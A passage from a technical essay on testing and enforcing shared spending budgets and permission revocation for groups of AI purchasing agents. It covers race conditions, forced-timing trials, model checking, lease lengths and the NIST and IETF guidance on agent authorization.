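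For each order, the supplier logs the grant, the user's confirmation, the agent instance, the idempotency key, and when it accepted or refused the order. The ledger records each movement of money between available, reserved, uncertain and spent. After every trial, the tester compares the supplier's log with the ledger and uses the supplier's log to determine what the company bought. The test software takes the time of the withdrawal from the supplier's clock, so a difference between clocks can't make the lag look shorter.

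Random timing seldom hits a narrow gap, as Zheng and colleagues' tests of database writes showed, so another 1,000 spending trials control the timing. The test software waits until exactly $20 is left, then lets all 20 agents request the balance before any can order. A system with the race condition could accept 20 orders and bring the total to $1,380, while a correct one accepts only one.

The tester then removes the atomic deduction and repeats the forced trials. If the test doesn't detect the overspending, its earlier passes are weak evidence that the system prevents it. Another 100 trials use real models instead of scripts, because a model may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or choosing a different chair. The main spending trials take 150 hours of running time, which 50 copies of the test system running in parallel could complete in three hours.

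### Why a pass doesn't rule out a race

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A company that met the same conditions 100,000 times a day could still have up to 100 failures a day. The estimate also applies only to the conditions tested. The DynamoDB race could happen only when one program was unusually slow while another deleted old plans, so a test without such a delay could have passed every time.

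The three purchasing workers show how timing can hide a race. Suppose each worker takes two steps. It reads the balance, then places a $200 order and writes back the figure it read minus $200. The six steps can run in 90 different sequences:

6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 90

The company stays within its $500 limit in only six of the 90 possible sequences, those in which each worker finishes before the next one starts. In the other 84, it spends $600. But if a tester starts the workers a minute apart, only the six safe sequences will occur, no matter how often the tester repeats the trial. With 20 workers there are about 8 × 10⁴¹ sequences, far too many to run.

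Model checking can cover every sequence of steps in a simplified description of the system, because many sequences pass through the same states. Zhu and Wang used it on small versions of their budget design. When model checking finds a violation, it reports the exact steps that led to it, and developers can turn those steps into a forced-timing test of the real program.

A model checker can't find a fault in something that its description of the system leaves out, such as a maintenance script that writes directly to the balance. Without a proof that covers any number of workers, a design that works for two may fail for 20. A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, so developers need tests as well as model checking.

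### What a system has to give up

During a network split, an enforcement point may be unable to check whether the owner has withdrawn the grant or other agents have spent the money. It must then refuse some valid requests or risk exceeding the limit. Dividing the budget beforehand lets each side spend its own share, but it doesn't help either side detect a withdrawal.

The owner can choose a longer lease so that the supplier refuses fewer valid orders, or a shorter one to limit the orders it accepts after the grant is withdrawn. Suppose the 20 agents together send four orders a second, and the supplier loses contact with the ledger for one minute just after renewing its lease. With a ten-second lease, the supplier refuses orders for 50 seconds and turns away 200 that may all be valid. With a five-minute lease, it refuses none. But if the owner withdraws the grant during a longer outage, the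 supplier could accept up to 1,200 late orders under the five-minute lease, compared with 40 under the ten-second one.

The issuer has a similar problem when it withdraws a permission. Parakhin notes that if the issuer waits for every agent to confirm the withdrawal, one offline agent can make the process hang or leave the permission in force. With leases, the issuer doesn't have to wait indefinitely.

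Owners can make different choices for different actions. Searching a catalogue with a minute-old permission does little harm, so a service could allow it during a split and still refuse payments.

NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US standards agency, warns that when agents ask for confirmation too often, users learn to click "allow" without thinking. A rule of one effect per confirmation protects against duplicates, but it is of little use if nobody reads the confirmations, so it is best kept for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

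### What standards bodies ask for

Official guidance on agents mostly covers who an agent is and what it may do. NIST's post recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It advises against giving agents their users' credentials or long-lived keys. Following this advice would prevent many of the renewal failures, but it wouldn't stop 20 properly identified agents from collectively exceeding a shared budget.

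*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for federal agencies and their cloud providers, gives the most specific advice on stale permissions. It recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. That limit is reasonable for a person at a keyboard, but the 20 purchasing agents could place 14,400 orders in that time. The draft states that immediate revocation everywhere "is not always possible" when services check tokens without contacting the issuer. It requires providers to tell agencies how revocation works and how far it extends. This comes close to requiring a stated maximum lag, but its section on revocation sets no figure. NIST (2026) announced the final version in September.

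The draft also suggests single-use tokens for high-risk applications. These limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but as the repeated bank transfer showed, they don't ensure one effect per confirmation.

The IETF and the OpenID Foundation, which develop many of the protocols behind online logins, have specifications that could help meet some of the requirements. NIST's post points to three:

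- **Rich Authorization Requests**, from the IETF, let a program request permission for a specific action instead of a broad category.
- **Transaction Tokens**, an IETF draft, carry the details of a permission along a chain of services and agents, so that it can narrow as they pass work on.
- **AuthZEN**, from the OpenID Foundation, gives services a standard way to ask a separate system whether to allow a request.

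AuthZEN could support a check at the commit point, but the developer still has to add that check and keep the answer from changing before the action takes effect. The other two describe a permission more precisely but don't track how much of it several agents have used. Zhou and Zhang draw a similar distinction between MCP and A2A, which standardize how agents prove their identity and request broad permissions, and research systems, which tie permission to individual operations.

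For withdrawals, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that tells an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. This would be useful after a theft, but it revokes too much for a manager who only wants to cancel a desk, because it would also stop other agents that rely on the manager's login. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a finished standard.

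In a March 2026 response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed decisions that agents expect from identity systems and what organizations have deployed. Parakhin quotes an earlier OpenID Foundation paper that calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains in which agents pass on narrower permissions without contacting the issuer. According to Parakhin, the Foundation has also proposed limiting how many times a credential can be used.

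NIST may produce more detailed guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organizations should revoke agents' keys and whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools. Their paper doesn't mention race conditions, shared budgets or a maximum revocation lag. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions with commercially available products. The first stage would cover agents inside an organization but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not deal with a remote ordering agent that still has the manager's cancelled request in its queue.
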